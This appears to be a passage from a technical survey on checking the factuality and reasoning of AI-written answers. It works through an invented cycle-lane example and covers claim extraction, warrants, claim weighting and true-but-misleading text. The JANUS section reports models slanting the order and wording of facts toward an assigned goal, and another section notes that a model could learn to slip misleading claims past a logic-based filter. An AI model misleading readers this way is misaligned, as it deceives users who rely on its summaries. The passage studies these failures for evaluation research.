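The method also assumes that valid steps exist to fill the gap. It defines a thought leap only for solutions that successfully reach their answer, and its training gaps came from complete solutions. Given the cycle-lane reply, a model trained this way might write a plausible explanation of how the lanes reduced injuries. That would make the leap harder to notice without adding any evidence for it.

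### How extraction can remove the conclusion

Sometimes the conclusion never reaches the verifier. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators that a high-level conclusion for the preceding sentences "usually does NOT contain a verifiable factual claim". This makes sense for summaries. If a reply lists five topics and then says it has covered a wide range of topics, checking the last sentence adds little. But an argument's conclusion often comes at the end too, and it makes a claim that the earlier sentences don't.

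The prompts for Claimify, their extractor, include several examples of sentences that draw a lesson from facts:

| Sentence, shortened | What the example extracts |
|---|---|
| This implies that John Smith is courageous. | Nothing |
| Therefore, using industry events can help new ventures, as Jane's experience shows. | Jane used an industry event to help a new venture. |
| US–China trade relations have mostly suffered since the introduction of tariffs, which underscores the importance of international cooperation. | US–China trade relations have mostly suffered since the introduction of tariffs. |
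| Monetising distribution channels can increase revenue, as MiniMax's launch of a product shows. | MiniMax launched the product, and the launch showed that monetising distribution channels can increase revenue. |

Claimify's examples about Jane and MiniMax both generalise from a single case, but only the MiniMax example keeps the general conclusion. The Jane example is in the prompt that filters out unverifiable content, and the MiniMax example is in the prompt that splits the remaining text. Claimify filters first, so it might remove a conclusion like the one in the MiniMax example before splitting the text.

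The guideline also affects extractors' coverage scores, because annotators followed it when they labelled the sentences used to calculate them. An extractor that drops a concluding sentence will therefore usually get credit for leaving out unverifiable content. Claimify might keep "The lanes have made cycling safer" because it is fairly specific, but would probably drop a final sentence such as "This shows the value of cycle lanes".

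Extractors should therefore keep conclusions and label them as inferences. Dropping them is reasonable if the goal is to count factual errors, but it makes a perfect score misleading for anyone deciding whether to accept the argument.

### Missing warrants in research reports

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that evaluates the logic of research reports separately from their factual accuracy. One of its eight criteria, based on Toulmin's work, is whether a report explains how its evidence leads to its conclusions and uses causal claims appropriately. Others include internal consistency, sufficient evidence, and suitable qualifications.

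Four language models wrote reports on questions from an existing research benchmark and two question-and-answer websites. For each pair of reports on the same question, another model turned the eight criteria into specific things to look for. Three trained annotators then each chose the better report, and the majority vote became the label. The resulting benchmark contains 1,572 labelled pairs.

Annotators agreed much more when they had criteria. Their agreement on which report was better (where 1 is perfect) was 0.37 without criteria, 0.67 with general definitions and 0.71 with tailored definitions. For the criterion on warrants, agreement was 0.73 with either set of definitions. People can therefore judge fairly consistently which of two reports explains its inferences better. This doesn't show that they could agree on whether a single report explains its inferences well enough.

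Zhao and colleagues also examined reports that often lost these comparisons, and found that missing warrants were a recurring fault. One report, on the market for laboratory devices that break open cells, claimed that growth in the biomedical industry had increased demand for the devices, but didn't explain which laboratory work was growing or why this would lead anyone to buy more of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest spelling out the mechanism: laboratories process more samples, so they have to break open more cells, their existing equipment can't keep up, and they buy more. Each link is a claim that someone could check. Zhao and colleagues don't say how often warrants are missing, so their finding is evidence that the problem occurs but not of how common it is.

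In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models detect such gaps when they judge reports. They sampled 300 reports and had a model make each one worse on one criterion, for example by removing a warrant from a causal argument. A judge failed if it rated the damaged report equal to or better than the original on that criterion. DeepSeek-V3 failed often on nearly every criterion. OpenAI's o3 was more selective, but it had a relatively high failure rate on warrants.

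Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models like o3 fill in the missing links themselves and so fail to detect that the report left them out. This is plausible, but GPT-5 is also a reasoning model and failed much less often, so the weakness may be specific to o3. If the explanation is right, a more capable judge could be worse at detecting a leap because it can easily justify it.

The researchers also trained their own judge, LogicJudge. Its choice matched the human choice on 73% to 75% of pairs, one to three percentage points more than the best existing single model on each set of questions. It still sometimes chose a padded version of a report over a shorter one that made the same argument.

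### Stating the warrant and checking it

One repair is to have the verifier write down the premise a step needs and check it as a separate claim. *Missci* (2024) applies this idea to health misinformation that cites real studies. Each argument in the dataset has an accurate premise from a study, a false conclusion, and at least one fallacious premise that connects them. For example, one argument starts from the finding that the coronavirus spike protein inhibits DNA repair and reaches its conclusion through a false equivalence, which treats two different things as the same.

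The dataset contains 208 such claims. According to *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), a model receives the false claim, the accurate premise and the relevant content of the study, and must write out the fallacious premise and name the type of fallacy. VeriCoT, by contrast, looks for premises that would make a step valid. Writing out the missing premise is useful in both cases, but someone still has to check whether it is true. The task in *Missci* is also easier than an ordinary check because the model is told that the conclusion is wrong.

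The main difficulty is choosing which warrant to write down. For the cycle-lane reply, the verifier could choose any of these:

| Possible warrant | Is it true? | Would it establish the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever injuries fall after lanes open, the lanes are the reason. | No | Yes |
| When injuries fall after lanes open, the lanes are usually the reason. | Needs evidence from many towns | Only as probable |
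| Lanes sometimes reduce injuries. | Probably | No |

The verifier should choose a warrant just strong enough to support the conclusion as the writer stated it, then search for evidence on that warrant. Choosing the strongest warrant would let it reject almost any argument, while choosing the weakest could lead it to confirm the warrant and miss that the conclusion still doesn't follow. This approach often turns a question about logic into a difficult question about evidence, which automatic verifiers don't handle well either.

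### Questions for different types of argument

Another repair doesn't require a complete list of premises. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common types of argument and attached critical questions to each. These questions point to the usual ways in which that type of argument goes wrong. For a longer reply about the town, a verifier might ask:

| Type of step | Example | Questions to ask |
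|---|---|---|
| From a change to its cause | Injuries fell after the lanes opened, so the lanes made cycling safer. | Could this be chance? Did anything else change? Did injuries also fall in towns without new lanes? |
| From an expert's opinion | The town's engineer calls the lanes safe, so they are safe. | Has the engineer studied injuries? Do other experts agree? |
| From a similar case | Lanes worked in the neighbouring town, so they will work here. | Do the towns have similar roads and traffic? |
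| From a sample | Twenty cyclists in a survey feel safer, so cyclists in the town feel safer. | How did the survey choose them? |

One advantage is that the questions can lead the verifier to information the answer doesn't mention. For example, asking whether anything else changed gives the verifier a reason to look for the number of cycle trips, and none of the answer's claims would do that.

The tailored criteria in *ReportLogic* work similarly, and they improved annotators' overall agreement slightly compared with general definitions. This gives some support for asking specific questions, although Zhao and colleagues tested comparisons between reports, not Walton's questions.

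A verifier could still choose the wrong type of argument or accept a weak answer to a good question. There is also no fixed point at which it has asked enough. It makes sense to spend most of this effort on the steps that the main conclusion depends on.

### Grading the strength of support

Verifiers differ in how much inference they allow between the evidence and the claim. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, the judge can mark a statement as fully supported if it is a "reasonable inference" from several points in the source. If a page gave the opening date and both injury counts, that judge might mark the claim that the lanes made cycling safer as fully supported.

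*CompareDR* (2026) is stricter. Its verifier may combine evidence from several sources but must not infer missing premises. If a source supports only one component of a claim, the verdict is "partial". The verifier also explains what the evidence makes more or less justified, without giving a score. For the cycle-lane reply, it could report that the records show that injuries fell but not why. This explanation is more useful to a supervisor than a verdict of "supported" or "does not follow".

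A verdict should also reflect how strongly the writer states the conclusion. "The lanes may have made cycling safer" needs much less evidence than "The lanes have made cycling safer". Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, penalise overstatement directly. They compare claims in AI-written health answers with expert reviews of the research, and their guideline treats overgeneralising as a contradiction. It allows "supported" only where no further inference is necessary. Their precision score is

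(share of claims supported) × (1 − share of claims contradicted)

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which eight are supported, one is unsupported and one overgeneralises. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.80 if the overgeneralised claim counted only as unsupported. However, the method needs an expert-written conclusion for comparison, which most open-ended questions lack. Grading support was also hard for people, as two experts gave the same label (supported, unsupported or contradicted) to only 69% of the claims.

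For simple statistical evidence, a supervisor can calculate the strength of support. Suppose that the lanes either had no effect or cut the risk of injury by a fifth, which is the effect that fits the counts best. If nothing else changed, each of the 90 injuries had a 1/2 chance of happening in 2023 if the lanes had no effect, and a 4/9 chance if they worked. The observed split of 50 and 40 is therefore more probable if the lanes worked, by a factor of

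(8/9)⁴⁰ × (10/9)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.7

Someone who began with even odds should now think it about 64% likely that the lanes worked. This is weak support, and the calculation assumes that only the lanes could have changed the number of injuries. Any other cause that cuts injuries by a fifth would fit the counts equally well. Even a much larger fall in injuries wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, but figures from similar towns that opened no lanes might help to do so.

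## Relevance and importance

The cycle-lane reply gets credit for correctly reporting that the mayor won re-election in 2021, although this has nothing to do with cycling safety. A supported claim that doesn't help answer the question is a filler claim. If every claim has equal weight, a filler claim raises the score as much as a supported claim about the number of injuries does.

### Two kinds of relevance

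A claim can bear on the question someone asked or on the conclusion that the answer draws. The two can come apart, as these claims from a longer invented reply show:

| Claim | Bears on the question? | Bears on a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| The town had 50 injuries to cyclists in 2022. | Yes | Yes, that cycling became safer |
| The lanes are 12 km long. | Yes, as background | No |
| Shops near the lanes sold more in 2023. | No | Yes, that the lanes helped the local economy |
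| The mayor won re-election in 2021. | No | No |

One way to test whether a claim is relevant to a conclusion is to ask whether the conclusion should change if the claim is false. The conclusion about safety should stay the same even if the mayor had lost the election. The length of the lanes helps readers picture the project, but the conclusion would be no weaker if they were 11 km long. But if the town had only 40 injuries in 2022, there was no fall in injuries to explain.

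The test has to specify how the claim is false, because a count of 49 instead of 50 would change little. It also has to consider claims together. Suppose the reply says that the lanes run only along main roads and that injuries fell only on side streets. Neither claim means much alone, but together they suggest that the lanes didn't cause the drop in injuries. Testing claims one at a time also fails when an answer cites two studies that are each enough to establish its conclusion. Either could be wrong without changing the answer, so both would look irrelevant.

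Relevant claims can still differ in importance, which is how much it matters if they are wrong. An answer about treating a sick dog might give a drug dose and the publication year of the study behind it. Both are relevant, since a vet may want to know how recent the evidence is. But a wrong dose could harm the dog, while a wrong year makes the evidence slightly harder to assess.

### Labels and filters

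FActScore's human annotators could label a claim irrelevant instead of checking it. Min and colleagues told them to do this when a claim clearly had nothing to do with the request and didn't belong in the biography. The published scores still count these claims as failures. The last column below leaves them out of the total.

| System | Labelled irrelevant | Published score | Score without irrelevant claims |
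|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 14.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 8.3% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 14.8% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

The order of the systems stays the same, but PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to 21.

The label also covers two different faults. Some claims were digressions, which were common only in PerplexityAI's biographies because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Others depended on an earlier claim that was unsupported. For example, if a biography wrongly says that a chemist became a minister, a description of her ministry is irrelevant too. A supervisor would want to know whether a claim was a digression or inherited an earlier error.

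SAFE goes further and discards claims that a model labels irrelevant, but Song and colleagues found that this filter also removes verifiable claims. They also estimated that with GPT-4, the instructions for SAFE's rewriting and filtering steps alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. Their system, VeriScore, has no relevance filter, so it would keep the claim about the mayor.

Filler claims distort the score, but filtering them out can also remove relevant claims that contain errors. *VetScore* therefore avoids filtering and instead gives low-risk claims less weight.

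### Core and claims that earn nothing

Repetition and trivial truths can also inflate a score. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, SAFE turned a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". To prevent this kind of inflation, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, add a selection step between splitting and checking. Core gives each claim a weight for informativeness:

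w = −log P(claim | background facts)

The background facts are things that are true of almost anything of the same kind. For biographies, they include "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A claim that is nearly certain given these facts has a weight close to zero, while a surprising one has a high weight. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions:

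- No selected claim may entail another.
- At least a chosen share of the selected claims must follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against bad splits.

Here is how this might work for six claims about the town, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Claim | Probability for a typical town | Weight | Selected? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town opened 12 km of cycle lanes in January 2023. | 0.1% | 6.9 | Yes | Yes |
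| The town opened cycle lanes in 2023. | 5% | 3.0 | No, the first claim entails it | Yes |
| The town has opened cycle lanes. | 50% | 0.7 | No, the first claim entails it | Yes |
| Injuries to cyclists fell by 25% from 2022 to 2023. | 5% | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| The mayor won re-election in 2021. | 10% | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
| The town has streets. | About 100% | 0 | No, it is trivial | Yes |

Core can exclude trivial claims by subtracting a small amount from every weight, which makes the trivial claims' weights negative. Counting all six claims gives a score of 83%, while counting only the three that Core selects gives 67%. Core uses the weights only to select claims, and each selected claim counts equally toward the score.

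The weights also discourage a writer from covering every possibility. "The coin landed heads and tails" could yield the whole statement and its two halves, one of which is true. Core keeps the whole statement because its improbability gives it more weight than the two halves combined, so the sentence scores 0% instead of 50%.

Jiang and colleagues tested Core on biographies from models that they had trained to write trivial or repetitive text:

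| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without Core, the much weaker GPT-2 outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies by writing almost nothing of substance. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies and added trivial sentences. With fewer than ten added sentences, the falsified biographies could outscore the originals on FActScore, but they never did when Core was used.

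Core also lowers the scores of some normal answers. With SAFE as the base method, the score for Mistral's normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, perhaps because Core removes the claims that are easiest to support.

Core keeps the claim about the mayor because it is informative, even though it isn't relevant. Jiang and colleagues can have a model judge whether the sentence each claim came from is relevant, then multiply the claim's weight by 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. This would reduce the weight of the claim about the mayor to zero, but the result then depends on the model's judgement of relevance.

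### Scoring the claims that matter most

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to label each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the question. The model must ignore whether the claim is true, so a false answer to the question still counts as vital. The paper then reports the share of vital claims that the evidence supports.

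To test this score, they collected model-written answers to 6,733 questions and made two altered versions of each, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it made false. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the false version changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence and left the rest alone.

| Questions | Claims counted | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact false |
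|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a single answer | All (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| With a single answer | Vital only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended | All (FActScore) | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Vital only | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

The new score is much more sensitive to a false key fact when the question has a single answer, mostly because few of the claims are vital. The altered answers had about 22 claims each, of which fewer than five were vital, so one error lowers the score by about 4 points when all claims are counted and by 22 when only the vital ones are. Answers to open-ended questions had about 12 vital claims out of 29, because it's less clear which facts in, say, a biography matter most. The advantage therefore nearly disappears on open-ended questions, where claim-by-claim checking is most needed.

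A stricter version flags any answer with an unsupported vital claim. It flagged 89.5% of the single-answer responses with a false key fact, but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones. A supervisor who rejected every flagged answer would discard almost half of the unaltered responses.

Neither score catches a missing key fact, because the removed fact is no longer among the answer's claims. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, therefore give weights to facts from outside sources and check which ones the answer covers. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r), meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience (s), meaning how important it is compared with the other facts. The fact's importance is

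α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the importance of the covered facts divided by the importance of all the facts. Suppose α and β are 1, and the sources provide three facts about the town. The falls in injuries and in trips get 5 for both ratings, so each has an importance of 2. The length of the lanes gets 3 for both, so its importance is 1. The cycle-lane reply omits the trips, so it covers 67% of the facts but only 60% of their importance. Omitting the length instead would have given it 80%.

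The six tested models covered a few highly important facts better than the full set of relevant ones. But the reference facts may have been incomplete, since the retrieved evidence supported at most 14% of any model's claims in biographies, far below the scores FActScore gave models on a similar task.

### Weighting claims by risk

*VetScore* treats importance as potential harm. A model rates how much harm could result if a claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). If h is this rating, the score is

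(sum of h^2.426 over supported claims) / (sum of h^2.426 over all claims)

With this exponent, claims rated 5 carry half of the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. Take an invented answer with four claims:

| Claim | Harm rating | Weight | Score if only this claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of the drug | 5 | 49.6 | 30% |
| Share of dogs that responded | 3 | 14.4 | 80% |
| How the drug works | 2 | 5.4 | 92% |
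| Year of the study | 1 | 1.0 | 99% |

Equal counting would give 75% in every row.

The weights made less difference than this example suggests. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the score had a correlation of 0.772 with a score based on expert labels. Leaving out the model's harm ratings raised the correlation slightly, to 0.788, even though the expert score included harm ratings. The weights did help to estimate the total unsupported risk in a passage, raising the correlation from 0.666 to 0.740. That total is more useful than a percentage for deciding which passages a vet should check first.

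Neither the VetScore paper nor Wanner and colleagues report whether their weights would change which model ranks first. Their results show that weighted scores respond differently to errors, but the ranking could stay the same if models that make more minor errors also make more serious ones.

The right weights also depend on what the score is for. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from, and suggest they may vary with the user and the type of question. A claim can be vital to the question without being dangerous, or the reverse. If someone asks when a drug went on sale, the year is the whole answer, but a dose mentioned in passing is the claim most likely to cause harm.

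### Relevance depends on the whole answer

All of these methods use the rest of the answer, although splitting was supposed to let a verifier judge each claim without it. Core compares every pair of claims. The model that picks out vital claims is given the question and the full list, and salience ratings depend on comparing each fact with the others. An example in *VetScore*'s guidelines shows why this is necessary. "The maximum dose tested was 8 mg/kg" gets a harm rating of 1 on its own, because it only describes a study. The rating rises to 4 when the claim appears beside "No adverse effects were observed at any dose level", because a vet could then read 8 mg/kg as a safe limit.

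Relevance may still be easier to judge than truth. For example, a model can tell that the mayor's re-election doesn't affect cycling safety without checking the town's election records. Because judging relevance doesn't require verifying the claims, separate verifiers can check them afterwards. *VetScore* offers some support for dividing the work this way. Models that gave a passage a risk-weighted score in one step reached a correlation of at most 0.48 with the expert-based score, while the best model using separate steps reached 0.76.

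The veterinary experts' ratings make the reply less convincing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.62 on whether the cited excerpts supported a claim, but only 0.46 on how much harm the claim could do. The comparison isn't entirely fair. The experts were given the evidence when they judged support, and finding it is often the hard part. They also chose from five ratings for harm but only two for support. Some of the disagreement came from experts who were consistently stricter or more lenient than others, which a statistical adjustment can partly correct. Still, grading importance was not easy, even for experts.

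Detailed criteria helped the models. Without them, Gemini 3.6 Flash's harm ratings correlated less closely with the experts' ratings (0.66 instead of 0.73). Someone has to write those criteria for each field, and a research report may cover several fields.

The reply is most convincing for obvious digressions. Recognising that a claim matters can require knowledge of the subject, especially when it matters only in combination with another claim. A judge might label the number of cycling trips as background if they haven't considered that the risk depends on how much people cycle. A supervisor who checked only the vital claims would then skip it.

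## Claims that are true but misleading

A text is misleading if it invites a belief that the available evidence doesn't warrant, whether or not the writer intends this. The original cycle-lane reply contains a false percentage and an invalid inference by its writer. Suppose the writer corrects the percentage and deletes the conclusion and the sentence about the mayor:

> The town opened 12 km of cycle lanes in January 2023. Injuries to cyclists fell from 50 in 2022 to 40 in 2023, a drop of 20%.

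Every claim now passes, and the reply draws no conclusion for a verifier to check. But someone who asked whether the lanes made cycling safer would probably still take the answer as a yes. The reply omits the fall in cycle trips, and injuries per 100,000 trips rose from 5.0 to about 5.7. At the 2022 rate, the 700,000 trips in 2023 would have led to 35 injuries instead of 40. The five extra injuries could be chance, but the figures give no reason to think that cycling became safer. This is a serious problem for premise (5), that nothing outside the claims matters.

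### Ways to mislead with true statements

The first example in the table comes from the shortened reply, and the others are invented.

| Mechanism | True statement | What a reader may infer | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Injuries to cyclists fell by 20%. | Each trip became safer. | Trips fell by 30%. |
| Order | The lanes opened on Station Road, and a shop there closed. | The lanes drove the shop out of business. | The shop closed the year before. |
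| Emphasis | Three paragraphs describe the fall in injuries, and half a sentence mentions the fall in trips. | The fall in trips hardly matters. | It reverses the comparison. |
| Choice of baseline | Injuries fell by a fifth from 2022 to 2023. | Injuries are on a downward path. | The town had 40 injuries in 2021 too. |
| Implicature | Some councillors backed the lanes. | Others did not. | All of them did. |

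Implicature is what a statement conveys beyond what it literally says. The philosopher Paul Grice, who introduced the term, argued that people interpret each other by assuming speakers are cooperative. They expect a speaker to give enough information, have grounds for it, stay relevant and be orderly. These expectations help to explain the other rows too. A reader who asks about safety and receives two injury counts will assume that the counts answer the question and that the writer hasn't left out anything that would change the answer.

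An implicature isn't part of the literal meaning, so a writer can cancel it without contradiction, as in "Some councillors backed the lanes, and in fact all of them did." A verifier that checks only the literal claim therefore never tests the implicature.

*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. One of its examples is a post with accurate poverty figures for two US presidencies. The post encourages readers to credit Trump's policies with reducing poverty and blame Biden's for increasing it, but gives too little attention to the pandemic and its temporary relief programmes.

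The RCMN dataset contains 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had examined. Yi assigned a main mechanism to 2,052 of them:

| Mechanism | Share |
|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration or distorted quantities | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% |
| Authentic material in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Attribution to the wrong person or source | 7.5% |

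Some of these categories involve false statements, which an ordinary claim check could catch. Fact-checkers also choose messages that look suspicious, so the shares don't measure how often each mechanism occurs in ordinary writing or in language models' answers.

### What paltering does to beliefs

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies paltering, the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. It gives the example of President Bill Clinton, who was asked about Monica Lewinsky in January 1998 and said "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made his statement technically true, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

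In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer, who was really a research assistant. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer planned to develop it commercially, and the students had instructions to ask how the buyer would use it. Some buyers told the truth and some lied. The rest paltered, giving true but misleading answers like "We have only ever developed residential property before."

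| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, once sellers knew the plan (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltering | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between paltering and lying were small enough to be chance, yet a claim-by-claim check would have passed the statement about past projects and failed the lie. The share of true claims can therefore be a poor guide to what a reader ends up believing. The study was small and the buyers were coached in how to mislead, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

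People also seem more willing to mislead with true statements than to lie. In another experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. When participants could either answer honestly or lie, 55% lied. When they could either answer honestly or give a true but misleading description of how well the car drove, 71% chose to mislead, even though this gave them a 60% chance of earning a bonus, compared with 80% for lying.

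In a survey of 184 executives, 52% reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21% for outright lies. This result needs more caution because Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has since been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. Three of her co-authors say she was involved in collecting data for this survey but not for the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on where the paper's data came from.

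### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests whether automatic checkers notice when a text presents true events in a misleading order. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, she left him, and she later went out with John. A version that puts the outing first suggests that Amy provoked the violence.

Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 instances based on summaries of books and television episodes. They built each one as follows:

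1. GPT-4o-mini split an accurate summary into events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the events by a controlled amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary from the shuffled list. It received one event at a time, with instructions to treat each as happening after the text so far.

The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that end up in the wrong order. If the true order is A, B, C, D and the new order is B, A, C, D, one of the six pairs is reversed, so the share is about 17%. Each accurate summary has four misleading versions, ranging from an easy one with 80% to 90% of the pairs reversed to an extremely hard one with 5% to 15%. In a manual review of 200 misleading summaries, nearly all kept the original events intact but had a different meaning.

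The checkers compared each summary with the original book or transcript. Zheng and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly how often a checker gives an accurate summary a higher score than a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | How it reads the summary | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 50.45% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.63% |
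| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 63.49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.23% |

FActScore did no better than chance, and a stronger verifier wouldn't help, because if every claim is true in both versions, even a perfect verifier gives both a perfect score. The splitter would have to extract the order of events as a separate claim, such as "Amy went out with John before Mike was violent." The whole-text results are more likely to improve with better models, since GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024.

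DoveScore, the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose, adds a check on order. A model sorts the claims into events and descriptions and checks both kinds against the source. It then lists the supported events twice, in the order that the source gives and in the order that the summary gives. The score is

α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, S_E is the share of events that are supported, and S_D is the share of descriptions that are supported. S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

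Suppose a report on the town has two descriptions and four events: the council approved the lanes, the shop closed, the lanes opened and injuries fell. All six claims are true, but the report puts the opening of the lanes before the closure of the shop. The four events form six pairs, one of which is reversed, so S_O is 5/6 and the score is (4/6 × 1 × 5/6) + (2/6 × 1), or 89%. FActScore would give the report 100%. DoveScore detects the swap but takes off only 11 points, the same as for swapping two unrelated events, even though this swap suggests that the lanes caused the shop to close.

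DoveScore's average AUC was 65.25%, almost 15 points above FActScore's with the same model but only one point above what that model scored when it judged the text as a whole. On the extremely hard versions, it scored 57.87%, slightly below the best whole-text judge. But unlike a single overall score, DoveScore shows which events are out of order.

### How a goal changes what a model presents

Language models can also write misleading text from true facts without being told to deceive. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 decision scenarios, such as a family choosing a health plan. Each scenario had six facts, three for the choice and three against. Each configuration summarised the facts once under a neutral instruction and once in a role with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in the plan.

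The goal made little difference to which facts the models included. They kept 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under the neutral instruction and 98.5% with a goal. The order of the facts changed more. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share with the favourable fact first rose by about 11 percentage points on average when the models had a goal. The wording also shifted. Each mention of a fact scored 1 if its wording favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal, and the average score rose by 0.20. The shift in wording was statistically significant in all 12 configurations, and the shift in order was significant in 11.

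The two summaries of the health plan illustrate the change in wording:

| Fact | Neutral summary | Summary with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The family may have to pay up to $8,900 a year. | Gives the figure, and later calls the limit high | "just $8,900", under "Manageable prescription costs" |
| The plan covers providers outside its network only in listed emergencies. | States the restriction, and later warns about unpredictable costs | "Emergency safety net" |

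The second summary also claims that the restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the six facts supports. A claim-level check could catch that addition, but it would probably pass "just $8,900". The measure is also limited because it compares a summary with the same model's neutral one, which in this example leaned slightly against the plan. Part of the shift in wording may come from such slants in the neutral summaries.

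Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries to check whether people agreed with the scores. For the 25 pairs with the biggest measured distortion, they picked the summary with a goal as the one that gave a more favourable impression than the facts warranted in 56% of their judgements, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the smallest. The measure captures something readers notice, but a high score doesn't reliably mean that a summary is misleading.

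Adding an instruction not to soften or amplify any fact reduced the average shift in wording from 0.18 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B, and from 0.23 to 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. This fix is easy to apply, but it works only if whoever writes the prompt wants a balanced summary.

The low rate of omission is only slightly reassuring, because the models had just six short facts and no reason to leave any out. A research agent may read hundreds of pages and choose a few dozen facts, so a goal could influence its selection much more.

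### Why a valid proof is not enough

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that systems which translate claims into logic will systematically miss some misleading ones. Such systems accept a claim if a solver can derive it from true premises. Suppose the only premise is "Tariffs for France will go up 10%", and the system has to check this claim:

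> Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%.

In logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so the claim follows from the premise and passes the check. But people who hear "A or B" usually conclude that A and B are each possible. Readers will therefore think that other European countries may face higher tariffs, which the premise doesn't support.

"If" causes a similar problem. In classical logic, the premise also entails "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", because a conditional is true whenever its second part is true. But readers tend to infer that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase.

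Chan and colleagues reply to three alternative views:

- **Add a second test to the test for logical soundness.** They reply that if a claim has to pass both tests, the system will reject reasonable inferences. For example, people who learn that a central bank may raise rates accept that it may not, although this doesn't follow in logic. If passing either test is enough, the misleading claims still get through.
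- **People who want to mislead have no need for "or" and "if".** They reply that someone could optimise a language model to get past a filter, and that it could learn to use such sentences.
- **Show users the proof and let them decide.** They reply that many users won't read proofs or notice what a conclusion implies. If users ask a language model to read the proof for them, they rely on its judgement again.

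The third reply is convincing. The second describes a possibility, but the paper has no experiment showing how often such sentences occur. The first applies only to systems that combine the two tests into one accept-or-reject decision. A system could instead report that a claim is both supported and likely to mislead.

The wider argument also holds for ordinary sentences without "or". A solver determines what follows from a statement's literal meaning, but readers also act on what the statement suggests. "Injuries fell by 20%" follows from the two injury counts, and a proof of it wouldn't include the missing trips.

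### Checking what a text implies

The most direct way to catch claims that are true but misleading is to write down what a text implies and check that too. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) introduced ClaimDecomp, a dataset built from 1,200 political claims on the fact-checking website PolitiFact. For each claim, annotators read the fact-checkers' explanation and wrote the yes-or-no questions that the explanation answers.

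One claim was that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. A literal question asks whether she made the purchase that day. An implied question asks whether it was improper insider trading. There was about one implied question per claim, and the researchers sorted these into four types:

| What someone needs to ask the question | Share |
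|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 38.8% |
| The background to the claim | 37.6% |
| An understanding of what the speaker is hinting at | 16.5% |
| Care with statistics | 7.1% |

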